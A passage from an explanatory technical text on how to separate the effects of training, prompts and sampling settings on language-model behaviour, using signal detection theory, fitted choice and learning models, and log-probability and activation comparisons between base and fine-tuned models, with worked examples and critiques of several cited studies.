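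If post-training had changed only the prior, the effect would be −3 in both columns. The additional −2 is an interaction between post-training and the examples, and it grows with the number of examples. Using the fitted b alone as the training-time contribution would omit this interaction.

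## Separating ability and preference from response tendency

The curves in the previous section describe how often a model shows a behaviour, but not whether it does so when it should. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests may be good at recognising danger, or it may refuse nearly everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two classes apart from the readiness to give one response. The theory grew out of experiments on how people perceive uncertain signals.

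### Hits and false alarms

For refusals, unsafe requests are the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from request to request along a bell curve, with a higher average for unsafe requests than for safe ones. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, two numbers describe the model:

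d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the model refuses readily.

Here is an invented model under two system prompts:

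| | Unsafe requests refused (H) | Safe requests refused (FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Permissive prompt | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

With the cautious prompt, z(H) is 1.28 and z(FA) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of 1.81 (calculated from unrounded values). The permissive prompt gives the same d′, so only the model's readiness to refuse has changed. Someone who tested only unsafe requests would see refusals fall by 20 percentage points and might conclude that the model had become worse at recognising danger.

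Accuracy would also mislead. If half of the requests are unsafe, accuracy is 80% with either prompt, which hides the change. If only 5% are unsafe, accuracy is 71% with the cautious prompt and 89% with the permissive one, which looks like a gain in ability.

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate always yield exactly one d′ and one c, so we can't tell from a single pair of rates whether the assumptions behind the formulas are wrong. Testing those assumptions requires both rates at several thresholds.

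### Refusals under 72 system prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured d′ and c for 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts with different priorities. In the "Refuse" prompts, they told the model to put preventing harm first; in the "Answer" prompts, to answer directly where possible; and in the "Evidence" prompts, not to guess when important information was missing. Each family had three versions (vague, explicit, and explicit with a default for uncertain cases), and each version had three wordings. Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

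The criterion, c, was 0.55 with Answer prompts and 0.30 with Refuse prompts, and it was lower with Refuse prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this drop would raise refusals from 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. More explicit prompts also increased the tendency to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36.

Sensitivity (d′) changed less than c. It was 2.46 with Answer prompts and 2.25 with Evidence prompts, but most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied between models. Making the prompts more explicit had no significant effect on d′. The ranges of 0.21 in d′ and 0.25 in c are in different units. A change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, whereas a change of 0.21 in d′ can come from a shift of only about 0.1 in each.

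The results support Gupta and Tanwisuth's conclusion that these prompts mainly changed the willingness to refuse. However, they don't directly show how well the models recognised danger, because the scoring treated all non-refusals alike, whether the model complied or offered a safe alternative. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. A new prompt tells it to offer safe alternatives, and it now refuses 60% of the unsafe requests and redirects another 30%. If it still refuses 10% of safe requests, its d′ falls to 1.53, although it still avoids complying with 90% of the unsafe ones.

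The labels add some uncertainty. A small Llama model classified each response without seeing the request. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help. The automated labelling marked six of the other 22 as refusals, and such errors directly change H and FA.

The figures for individual frontier models are even less certain. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each. In an analysis that gave all 13 models the same 28 requests, only 8 of the requests were unsafe. With so few, a model may well refuse them all, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore added half a response to each count, so that a model refusing 24 out of 24 gets a hit rate of 24.5/25, or 98%. With this correction, the size of d′ depends partly on the number of requests.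 However, the main effects on c had the same direction in this smaller analysis.

### Temperature and unequal spread

Paying people more for each hit makes them say "yes" more readily, but doesn't improve their eyesight. Sampling temperature might work similarly, because it changes how a model turns logits into choices without changing the logits. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature changes only the criterion.

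The task was answering factual questions. Correct answers were the signal, incorrect answers were the noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Sensitivity here measures how well that average distinguishes a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, not how many questions it gets right.

Three small open models answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 answers. Cacioli measured sensitivity partly by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on one of the two question sets, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased both the AUC, from 0.75 to 0.86, and the criterion, from −2.51 to −1.43. Accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. AUC rose and accuracy fell for every model on both question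 sets.

The model didn't learn anything as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures make it choose unlikely tokens more often. This probably produces low-probability wrong answers, which are easy to tell from correct ones. Changing the temperature also changes the answers, whereas people in the payment experiment see the same images whatever the payment.

Cacioli also tested the assumption that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they do, plotting z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. The paper reports a range of 0.52 to 0.84, though another passage gives 0.87 as the top of the range for the base model. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more among correct answers than among incorrect ones.

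When the two bell curves have unequal spread, changing the criterion alone can change d′. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a model starts with the cautious rates from the invented example, 90% and 30%. If the criterion rises until the false-alarm rate is 10%, the hit rate falls to 80%, rather than the 70% expected with equal spread. The formula then gives a d′ of 2.1 instead of 1.8, although neither curve has moved.

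Cacioli therefore used d_a, a version of d′ that allows for different spreads, but the estimates of the spread are uncertain. For the base model at a temperature of 1, the slope was 0.78, but a second method gave a ratio of 1.17, which by the paper's definition would mean that incorrect answers vary more. The scoring program also marked many correct answers as wrong, which would make the models look less sensitive than they were. A human check found that this error rate was 30%.

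Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal spread without testing it. If the slope for refusals were also 0.6, an increase in false alarms from 4% to 7% would lower the calculated d′ by about 0.1 without any change in the underlying evidence. That is about half the difference they found between Answer and Evidence prompts.

### Whether sensitivity is the learned part

It is tempting to treat d′ as what the model has learned and c as how it expresses this under particular conditions. But a model can learn to be cautious, and a prompt can make it worse at telling two classes apart. Cacioli's results for Llama 3 8B include a real two-by-two comparison:

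| | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d_a), base model | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Sensitivity (d_a), instruction-tuned model | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Criterion (c), base model | −2.51 | −1.92 |
| Criterion (c), instruction-tuned model | −2.85 | −2.40 |

At a temperature of 1, instruction tuning hardly changed sensitivity but lowered the criterion by 0.48. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly adjusts the response policy. At a temperature of 0.1, however, instruction tuning raised sensitivity by 0.40 and lowered the criterion by 0.34. The measured effect of training on sensitivity therefore depends on the temperature at which the models are compared. Instruction tuning lowered the criterion at both temperatures, so the criterion is at least partly learned.

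The refusal data also show that the criterion, c, doesn't depend only on the prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial η², the share of the variation explained by one factor after setting aside what the others explain. For c, it was 0.94 for the choice of model and 0.29 for the prompt family. The differences between models can't be assigned to particular training decisions.

Prompting can also change sensitivity. In a smaller test by Cacioli, a prompt meant to make the instruction-tuned models conservative lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and moved the criterion by at most 0.11. Post-training can affect sensitivity too, for instance when a model judges who wrote a text. An analyst should therefore treat sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) as separate behavioural measures, and estimate a training-time contribution, an inference-time contribution and an interaction for each.

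### Learning rates that describe the prompt

Preferences often have no correct answer from which to count hits and false alarms. Analysts fit choice models instead, such as the earlier formula p = σ(βΔv), where β is the consistency of the choices. In a bandit task, like the slot-machine game described earlier, the values also change as results come in. A common rule updates the value V of the chosen option after each reward r:

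V ← V + A(r − V)

A is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If V starts at 0 and A is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.2, another raises it to 0.36, and a round without a reward lowers it to 0.29. The probability of choosing option X over Y is σ(τ[V(X) − V(Y)]), where τ is the inverse temperature and has the same effect as β.

The weights stay the same throughout the game, so this learning happens in the prompt, where the model receives a list of its earlier choices and their results before each new choice. The parameter A describes how strongly a new line in that list affects the next choice, and is unrelated to the learning rate developers set when training a network. Training still shapes A, just as it shapes the effect of examples in a prompt. Fitting the rule to two checkpoints under the same conditions would measure that contribution.

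In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted this rule to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition, choosing between two planets that might hold gold. In one version, both planets held gold 25% of the time, and in the other, the rates were 75% and 25%. The researchers used four combinations of temperature and top-p, the setting that removes the least likely tokens.

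The models usually settled on one planet and stayed there, even when both gave equal rewards. The fitted learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22 when rewards were equal, and the average inverse temperatures were between 4.998 and 4.999, just below the maximum of 5 that the analysis allowed.

As with β earlier, an estimate at the limit shows only that the data favour a high value, not how high. Wang and colleagues also calculated the reliability of each parameter, meaning how much of its variation reflects stable differences between games. With equal payouts, it was high for the learning rate but near zero for the inverse temperature. Every game had almost the same inverse temperature, so there were hardly any differences to measure. (With unequal payouts, the reliability of τ varied between models and settings.)

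The limit on τ also stops the formula from matching the behaviour. At the strictest settings with equal payouts, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of unrewarded rounds. If a model has always chosen planet X, its value for X will be around 0.25, the average payout, and its value for Y will still be 0. With τ = 5, the formula predicts that the model will choose X again 78% of the time. To predict the observed 97%, τ would have to be about 14.

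A tendency to repeat the last choice, regardless of its value, would explain the data at least as well. The formula has no term for repetition, so this tendency can appear as a high τ. The formula also cannot explain why the models nearly always picked X first, because both values start at zero and so it predicts an even split. Wang and colleagues first describe the ceiling as genuine determinism, but later leave open whether the formula is wrong for these models.

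Some of the determinism also came from the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. With two options, a top-p of 0.5 has almost the same effect, because it discards the second option whenever the first has a probability of at least 50%. Two of the four combinations of settings used that top-p, one of them with a temperature of zero. In those two conditions, a high τ is weak evidence about the weights. τ also reached its ceiling at ordinary settings, which is better evidence that the model has a strong preference, but the size of that preference remains unknown.

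### Parameters that leave different traces

A fit is more informative when each parameter affects a different part of the behaviour. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task to achieve this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then says which one is biased. Unlike in a bandit task, only this final answer earns points, so gathering evidence and using it are separate steps.

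The researchers split each player's losses in the same way. Suppose the best possible strategy succeeds 68% of the time, an ideal reasoner given only the model's evidence succeeds 62% of the time, and the model itself succeeds 50% of the time. The model then loses 6 percentage points by gathering poor evidence and 12 by using it badly.

Their behavioural model has parameters for several possible faults. One describes how memory weights the evidence. At zero, all evidence counts equally, while positive values favour recent evidence and negative values early evidence. Another, κ, describes how sharply the final answer follows the remembered evidence. If that evidence gives the four buttons probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the player names the first button 60% of the time with κ = 1 and 96% of the time with κ = 3. Other parameters cover how closely button presses follow the evidence,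 the tendency to repeat the last press, preferences for particular buttons and attention to which buttons are available.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted this to 38 agents: 36 combinations of language model and reasoning setting, a pool of human players, and an optimal strategy. To see what each parameter does, they started from the fit to the optimal strategy and changed one parameter at a time. Lowering κ increased only the loss from using evidence, by 39 points. Making presses follow the evidence less closely increased only the loss from gathering it, by 7 points. Poor memory increased both. Because these effects differ, the parameters can be distinguished from the data, at least for players near the optimal strategy.

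The separation fails for players that choose almost at random. The answer depends on κ multiplied by the remembered evidence, so when κ is close to zero, good and bad memory produce nearly the same answers. The product βΔv has the same problem. The researchers tested parameter recovery by simulating data with known values and checking whether fitting returned them. They report that recovery worked overall, but warn that the memory parameter is only weakly identifiable for these players.

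Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the loss from using evidence by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from gathering it by only 3.0. In the fits, memory moved closer to equal weighting and κ increased. These changes are inference-time contributions, since each model had the same weights at both settings.

The paper's evidence about training is weaker. Among 19 open models, the type of training explained 86% of the variance in success, compared with 9% for model size. But the groups also differed in how much they could write. Base models were limited to one token and chain-of-thought models to 500, while reasoning models could write more. The 86% therefore combines the effects of weights and reasoning length.

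### Weighing information against kindness

If a friend bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five, "it was terrible" is informative and "it wasn't amazing" is kinder. In 2020, Yoon and colleagues published a mathematical model of how people make this choice. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to language models that had to pick one of eight remarks about a cake, a poem or something similar. The probability of remark u is proportional to

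exp(α[ω₁I(u) + ω₂S(u) + ω₃R(u)])

I is the log-probability that the listener works out the speaker's true rating, and S is the average rating the listener will infer. R measures how well the remark projects the image the speaker wants to give. The parameter φ describes that image, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The three weights ω are shares that add up to 1, and α measures how consistently the speaker follows them.

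An invented example with two remarks and no R shows how the weights affect the speaker's choice. After "terrible", the listener is 80% sure of one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the listener is 30% sure of one star and expects 2.2. With α = 4 and weights of 0.8 for information and 0.2 for kindness, the speaker says "terrible" 91% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this falls to 30%.

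Murthy and colleagues measured how a model interprets each remark by asking it separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a speaker who gave one star thought the cake was terrible. The answers determine I and S without using the main choices. Like a pair of options with a known difference in value, they help to separate the weights from α.

The researchers varied the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the training:

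- **System prompt.** They told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The informative goal raised φ and the weight on information. The kind goal lowered both and raised the weight on image. People given the same goals changed in similar ways on some parameters, but by less.
- **Reasoning effort.** φ was 0.23 higher at low effort, and 0.21 higher at medium effort, than in models without reasoning. However, the models without reasoning were different models. The comparison set Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 3.7 Sonnet, for example, and GPT-4o against o4-mini, so it mixes the effects of weights and reasoning. Only the comparison between low and medium effort kept the weights the same, and there φ did not differ significantly.
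- **Training.** They trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two sets of preference data with two algorithms, and fitted the parameters at successive checkpoints. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information, while data that emphasised harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness. The starting model seemed to matter more than either the data or the algorithm.

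Both starting models had already received instruction tuning, so the checkpoints cover only the last part of post-training. Two starting models are also too few to identify which feature of Qwen or Llama made the difference. The fit is fairly loose. On held-out data from the commercial models, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. If the error was measured on the probability of each remark, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

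The design's strength is that it uses the same parameters to measure the effects of changes in training and in response conditions. The results show that both can change the weight on information. This weight might have looked like a passing response to instructions if only the prompt had varied, or like a fixed value of the model if only training had varied.

Murthy and colleagues gave the goal prompts to the commercial models and trained the open ones, so they did not combine the two kinds of change. Giving the goal prompts to every checkpoint would also measure the interaction between training and prompting. Suppose training raises a model's usual weight on information from 0.5 to 0.7. If a prompt asking for kindness lowers the weight to 0.2 before training and to 0.4 afterwards, its effect is −0.3 both times, and training has only changed the starting point. If the weight is still 0.6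 with that prompt after training, the prompt's effect has shrunk to −0.1, so training has also made the model less responsive to the request for kindness.

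## Measuring what fine-tuning and the prompt add to one answer

### Subtracting log-probabilities

A fitted parameter such as the weight on kindness summarises many responses. For a single answer, an analyst who has token probabilities from a fine-tuned model and its base model can measure the effect of fine-tuning by subtraction:

log π_tuned(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same subtraction, done token by token, also shows which tokens fine-tuning made more likely. Both models have to score the same text after the same prompt.

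Suppose a base model refuses a borderline request 20% of the time and otherwise complies, and fine-tuning raises the refusal rate to 65%. The log-probability of refusing rises by 1.18 and that of complying falls by 0.83.

These two numbers have a further meaning if the fine-tuning was reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the base model. Such training looks for the model that maximises

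average reward − β × KL(π_tuned ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence is the average of the log-probability difference above, taken over the answers the tuned model gives. In the example it is about 0.5. β is the strength of the penalty, and has nothing to do with the consistency parameter of the choice models. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best possible model by setting the derivative to zero for every answer while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1:

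π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

r(x,y) is the reward for answer y, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

If the reward is 2 for refusing and 0 for complying, and β is 1, refusing has a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and complying has a weight of 0.8. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, so the model refuses 65% of the time. Log Z is 0.82, so the two differences above are 2 − 0.82 = 1.18 and 0 − 0.82 = −0.82.

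From the two models, we can recover the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, divided by the penalty strength β, but not the rewards or β separately. Here that ratio is 2, which is also the change in the log-odds of refusing. Rewards of 10 and 0 with β = 5 would produce the same model, as would rewards of 5 and 3 with β = 1. In the second case, complying becomes less likely even though training gave it a positive reward.

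Comparing one answer's difference across prompts can mislead because Z depends on the prompt. If the base model already refuses a second request 90% of the time, and the rewards are the original ones, the tuned model refuses it 98.5% of the time. The log-probability of refusing then rises by only 0.09, compared with 1.18 for the first request, even though the log-odds rise by 2 for both requests.

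The identity describes an ideal, and Fan notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that one can write any fine-tuned model in this form by defining an "implicit reward" equal to β times the log-probability difference. Because this works for any fine-tuned model, it is not evidence that the developer used that reward in training. The log-probability difference is still a valid training-time contribution, however the developer trained the model.

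### Turning fine-tuning up and down

An analyst can also multiply the difference by a factor λ and add it back to the base model's log-probabilities. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for the ideal model, this gives exactly the result of training with a penalty of β/λ. In the first example, λ = 0.5 gives a refusal rate of 40% and λ = 2 gives 93%.

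To generate text this way, they run both models and combine their logits before each token:

logits = λ × tuned logits + (1 − λ) × base logits

Working one token at a time only approximates the intended change to complete answers, as with low-temperature sampling. Liu and colleagues compared the combined models with models retrained at the corresponding penalty, and report that the two behaved very similarly. This comparison supports the method better than the derivation does, because the derivation assumes a perfectly trained model. Large values of λ extrapolate beyond anything that was trained. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter model listed steps at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 its words began to run together.

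Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the combined probabilities.

Mitchell and colleagues had earlier used the difference to separate two stages of training. They computed it from a small pair of models and added it to a large base model, for example

Llama 2 base 70B + (Llama 2 chat 7B − Llama 2 base 7B)

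One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours places as answers but can't identify the right one. The large base model has learned the birthplace but may continue with a year. Adding the difference between the small chat and base models to the large base model makes places more likely, and the right place can then be selected using what the large model has learned. The opposite combination adds the difference between a large chat model and its base model to a small base model. These two combinations and the ordinary small and large chat models form a two-by-two comparison of pretraining size and fine-tuning size.

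Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families on 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Scaling up pretraining mostly made answers more factual, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly made them more helpful. Adding the difference that fine-tuning made in the small model to the large base model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality from the small chat model to the large one. GPT-4 judged the answers, and it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77%, so the human ratings were probably less reliable.

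Adding the small pair's difference to a large model also assumes that fine-tuning changes the log-odds between any two answers by the same amount at both sizes. The comparison can't test this assumption by itself. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the result as the model one would get by training the large base model on the small pair's implicit reward. If fine-tuning would have taught the large model something different, the combination is a poor estimate of what it would have learned.

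More recent work uses the same arithmetic to study what fine-tuning did. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logit differences to reveal the objective of a fine-tune. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sets λ below zero, which reverses the fine-tuning and goes past the base model. If fine-tuning suppressed a failure, this should make the failure common enough to observe. According to the paper, the same λ produces a different shift for each fine-tune, so λ = −1 in one model isn't comparable to λ = −1 in another. It recommends the KL divergence from the base model as a common scale. For six fine-tunes of one base model, curves of the failure rate against that divergence approximately coincided over about four powers of ten. All six shared a prompt and a type of failure, so the result doesn't show that the scale works across prompts.

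### Splitting the forward pass

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) splits each layer's output into a pretraining component and a fine-tuning component, which shows what fine-tuning did inside the network. Subtraction at the model's output doesn't show this. The method runs the tuned model on a prompt and, at every layer, also feeds the tuned model's current internal state into the same layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the tuned layer's output minus this is the fine-tuning component. Since each layer adds its output to a running sum, the final state is exactly the initial state plus the two components from all the layers.

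TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, compares the totals at the last token of the prompt:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

F is the sum of the fine-tuning components over the layers, and P is the same sum for the pretraining components. ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the model twice.

Nuti and colleagues tested nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for ordinary web text, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight models and 0.63 in the ninth. TuCo was also lower on several kinds of prompts designed to get around safety training.

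They then multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer, and this changed the models' behaviour. On 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and opinions, choosing the best of seven factors for each set raised agreement by 1.6 to 5.2 points on average, depending on the model. Choosing the factor that most reduced agreement lowered it by 2.8 to 25.2 points. On MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice subject tests, the best factors significantly improved results on 71% of the tasks, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.7 points. The researchers chose each factor on one part of the questions and measured its effect on the rest, so the gains don't come merely from picking the highest of seven chance results.

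They don't show that TuCo measures how much fine-tuning changed a particular answer. Nuti and colleagues give a two-layer example in which it clearly doesn't. A single number, starting at 0, represents the internal state. In the pretrained model, the first layer adds 1 and the second adds a copy of its input, so the state goes from 0 to 1 to 2. In the tuned model, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so the state goes from 0 to 2 and stays there.

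| | State before the layer (tuned model) | Pretraining component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | | 3 | −1 |

TuCo is 1/(3 + 1) = 25%. But both models end at 2, so each answer has the same probability under both models, and the log-probability difference is zero. A component can also be large without affecting the answer if it raises the logits of all candidate tokens equally.

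The ratio can also be too small. In an invented example, the state is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The pretrained model's first layer adds 0.1 and its second adds nine times its input, which gives a final value of 1 and a 73% chance of "yes". Fine-tuning changes only the first layer, which now adds 0.2. The second layer then adds 1.8, so the final value is 2 and the chance of "yes" rises to 88%. Fine-tuning caused the whole rise, but its component is only 0.1 of the 2, so TuCo is 5%. The method counts the second layer's larger output as pretraining, although that output grew only because fine-tuning had changed the layer's input.

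Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuning component stays small enough relative to the pretraining component at every layer, the two models must end in similar states. The guarantee is very loose because it includes a factor of (1 + K)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and K limits how much a pretrained layer's output can change when its input changes. With K = 1 and 32 layers, that factor is about four billion. The guarantee also uses the largest ratio at any layer, whereas TuCo uses only the ratio of the totals.

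Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo with a similar ratio computed from the difference between the two models' final states. They used prompts that listed questions such as "Could you tell me if penguins can fly?", each answered "No". As the list grew, TuCo at first rose while the ratio based on final states fell. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning was more active internally even though the output no longer changed. That may be useful to someone studying the mechanism, but the output difference is the right measure of the training-time contribution to an answer, because it compares what the two models would do.

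### How far a context moves the answer

The same subtraction works for the prompt, with the weights fixed and a piece of text added or removed. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context c for a question q as

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a|c, q) log[p(a|c, q) / p(a|q)]

This is the KL divergence again, now between the answers a model gives with the context and those it gives on average. The susceptibility score belongs to the entity (the person, place or thing) that the question is about. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

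χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

A score of zero means no context changes the answers. The highest possible score is the uncertainty about the model's answer when the context is unknown.

In these definitions, p(a|q) is the model's average answer over the contexts, which can differ from its answer without context. Suppose a model names Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia 90% of the time without context. An irrelevant sentence leaves this at 90%, and a false one lowers it to 30%. If all other answers are treated as one, the scores relative to the answer without context are 0 for the irrelevant sentence and 1.03 for the false one. But if the two contexts are equally common, the average is 60%, and the scores relative to that average are 0.23 and 0.18, which makes the irrelevant sentence look more persuasive. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, only 6 of the 600 contexts for each question mentioned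 any given entity, so the average was probably close to the answer with an irrelevant context and the problem was small, though it might be larger with a different mix of contexts.

Both scores were computed for six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of question and 100 entities for each kind, half of them invented. Contexts that mentioned the entity were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't on 95–100% of the open questions, depending on the model. For yes-or-no questions, adding "Definitely" to a statement mostly made it more persuasive.

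A high persuasion score doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepted what the context stated, because a context that confirms a hesitant answer also changes the probabilities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, contexts that got the model to give their answer scored significantly higher than the others on 59% of the open question types, but on only 34% of the yes-or-no ones. The log-probability difference for the answer in question shows the direction of the change, which the average does not show.

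Susceptibility is an imperfect measure of how firmly training has fixed a fact. In the same model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 open question types. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Low susceptibility can have other causes. The smallest model showed no significant difference between real and invented entities, and a model that ignored its prompt would score zero for both. Susceptibility combines the prior and the evidence, whereas the curves fitted to examples in the prompt give them separate parameters. Du and colleagues looked only at the first token of the answer, so two answers that begin with the same token count as one.

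### When a passage repeats what the model has learned

Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a prompt contributed to a response. Most methods remove text and measure the effect. The simplest version scores a passage by taking the log-probability of the response with every passage present and subtracting the log-probability of the same response with that passage removed. Other methods remove random sets of passages and fit a linear model to the results, or average a passage's effect over many combinations of the other passages, as the Shapley value does.

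These scores become hard to interpret if the model has already learned what the passage states. The table gives invented probabilities of a correct answer, before and after fine-tuning on the passage:

| | Without the passage | With the passage | Passage's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 90% | 2.89 |
| After fine-tuning | 85% | 95% | 0.11 |

The passage supports the answer equally well in both rows, but fine-tuning has made the passage nearly redundant. The interaction is −2.78, and it is also strongly negative in log-odds, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't explain it. Someone who saw only the second row couldn't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or the model had already learned its contents.

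Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, built a benchmark for this problem. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three come from a collection of texts the researchers used to fine-tune the model, and three from a collection they held out. They tested four attribution methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, the larger with 32 billion parameters.

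Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from the three methods that use the response's log-probability mostly fell, as in the invented table. Scores from the fourth method, TokenShapley, which uses internal states, changed only slightly.

A removal score measures the effect of removing text, so it should fall if that effect shrinks after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues treat the unstable rankings as a failure because they want a passage that supports the answer to keep its score regardless of what the model learned in training. This makes sense for choosing citations, since a reader who wants to check the answer needs the passage even if the model could answer without it.

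The researchers also tested whether the scores could be used to tell where the knowledge came from. They labelled each passage as knowledge from the weights or from the context, assuming that removing a relevant passage has little effect if the model has already learned it. They kept only questions that the tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the base model got wrong. Guessing would label half of the passages correctly, and the best method was right for 52%. On the two smaller models, the scores separated the sources no better than chance, whatever the cut-off between the two labels.

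Part of this failure may come from the labels. The benchmark records which collection a passage came from, not whether the model learned anything from it or used it. Removing an irrelevant held-out passage has little effect, so two of the methods would label it as knowledge from the weights and be marked wrong. The held-out texts were not used in fine-tuning, but Llama and Qwen may have seen similar material in pretraining, whose data aren't public. If a passage used in fine-tuning and a held-out one contain the same fact, removing either has little effect because the other is still there.

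Even with perfect labels, a method that only removes text from one model's prompt would have limited success, because it leaves the weights' contribution in place. Trinh and colleagues make the same point about all four methods. An analyst with both the base and tuned weights can fill in all four cells of the table for each passage. A passage that affects the base model's answer but not the tuned model's probably repeats something learned in fine-tuning. One that affects neither answer is irrelevant, repeats something learned in pretraining, or is duplicated elsewhere in the prompt. Removing all the passages at once would rule out duplication, and checking whether each passage supports the answer would identify the irrelevant ones.

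## Comparing what a model represents with what it answers

When fine-tuning makes a correct answer less likely, comparing the answer's log-probability before and after gives the size of the drop but not the reason. The model's activations may no longer contain the information the answer needs, or they may still contain it and fine-tuning has changed the readout, the step that turns that information into an answer. To tell these apart, an analyst has to measure both the activations and the answers on the same items, before and after fine-tuning.

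### The procedure

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a judgement with known correct answers. Laubrock's main question was whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The prompt contains the whole text, so the model doesn't need to recall any facts, and a classifier that only counts words can confirm that the texts contain enough evidence.
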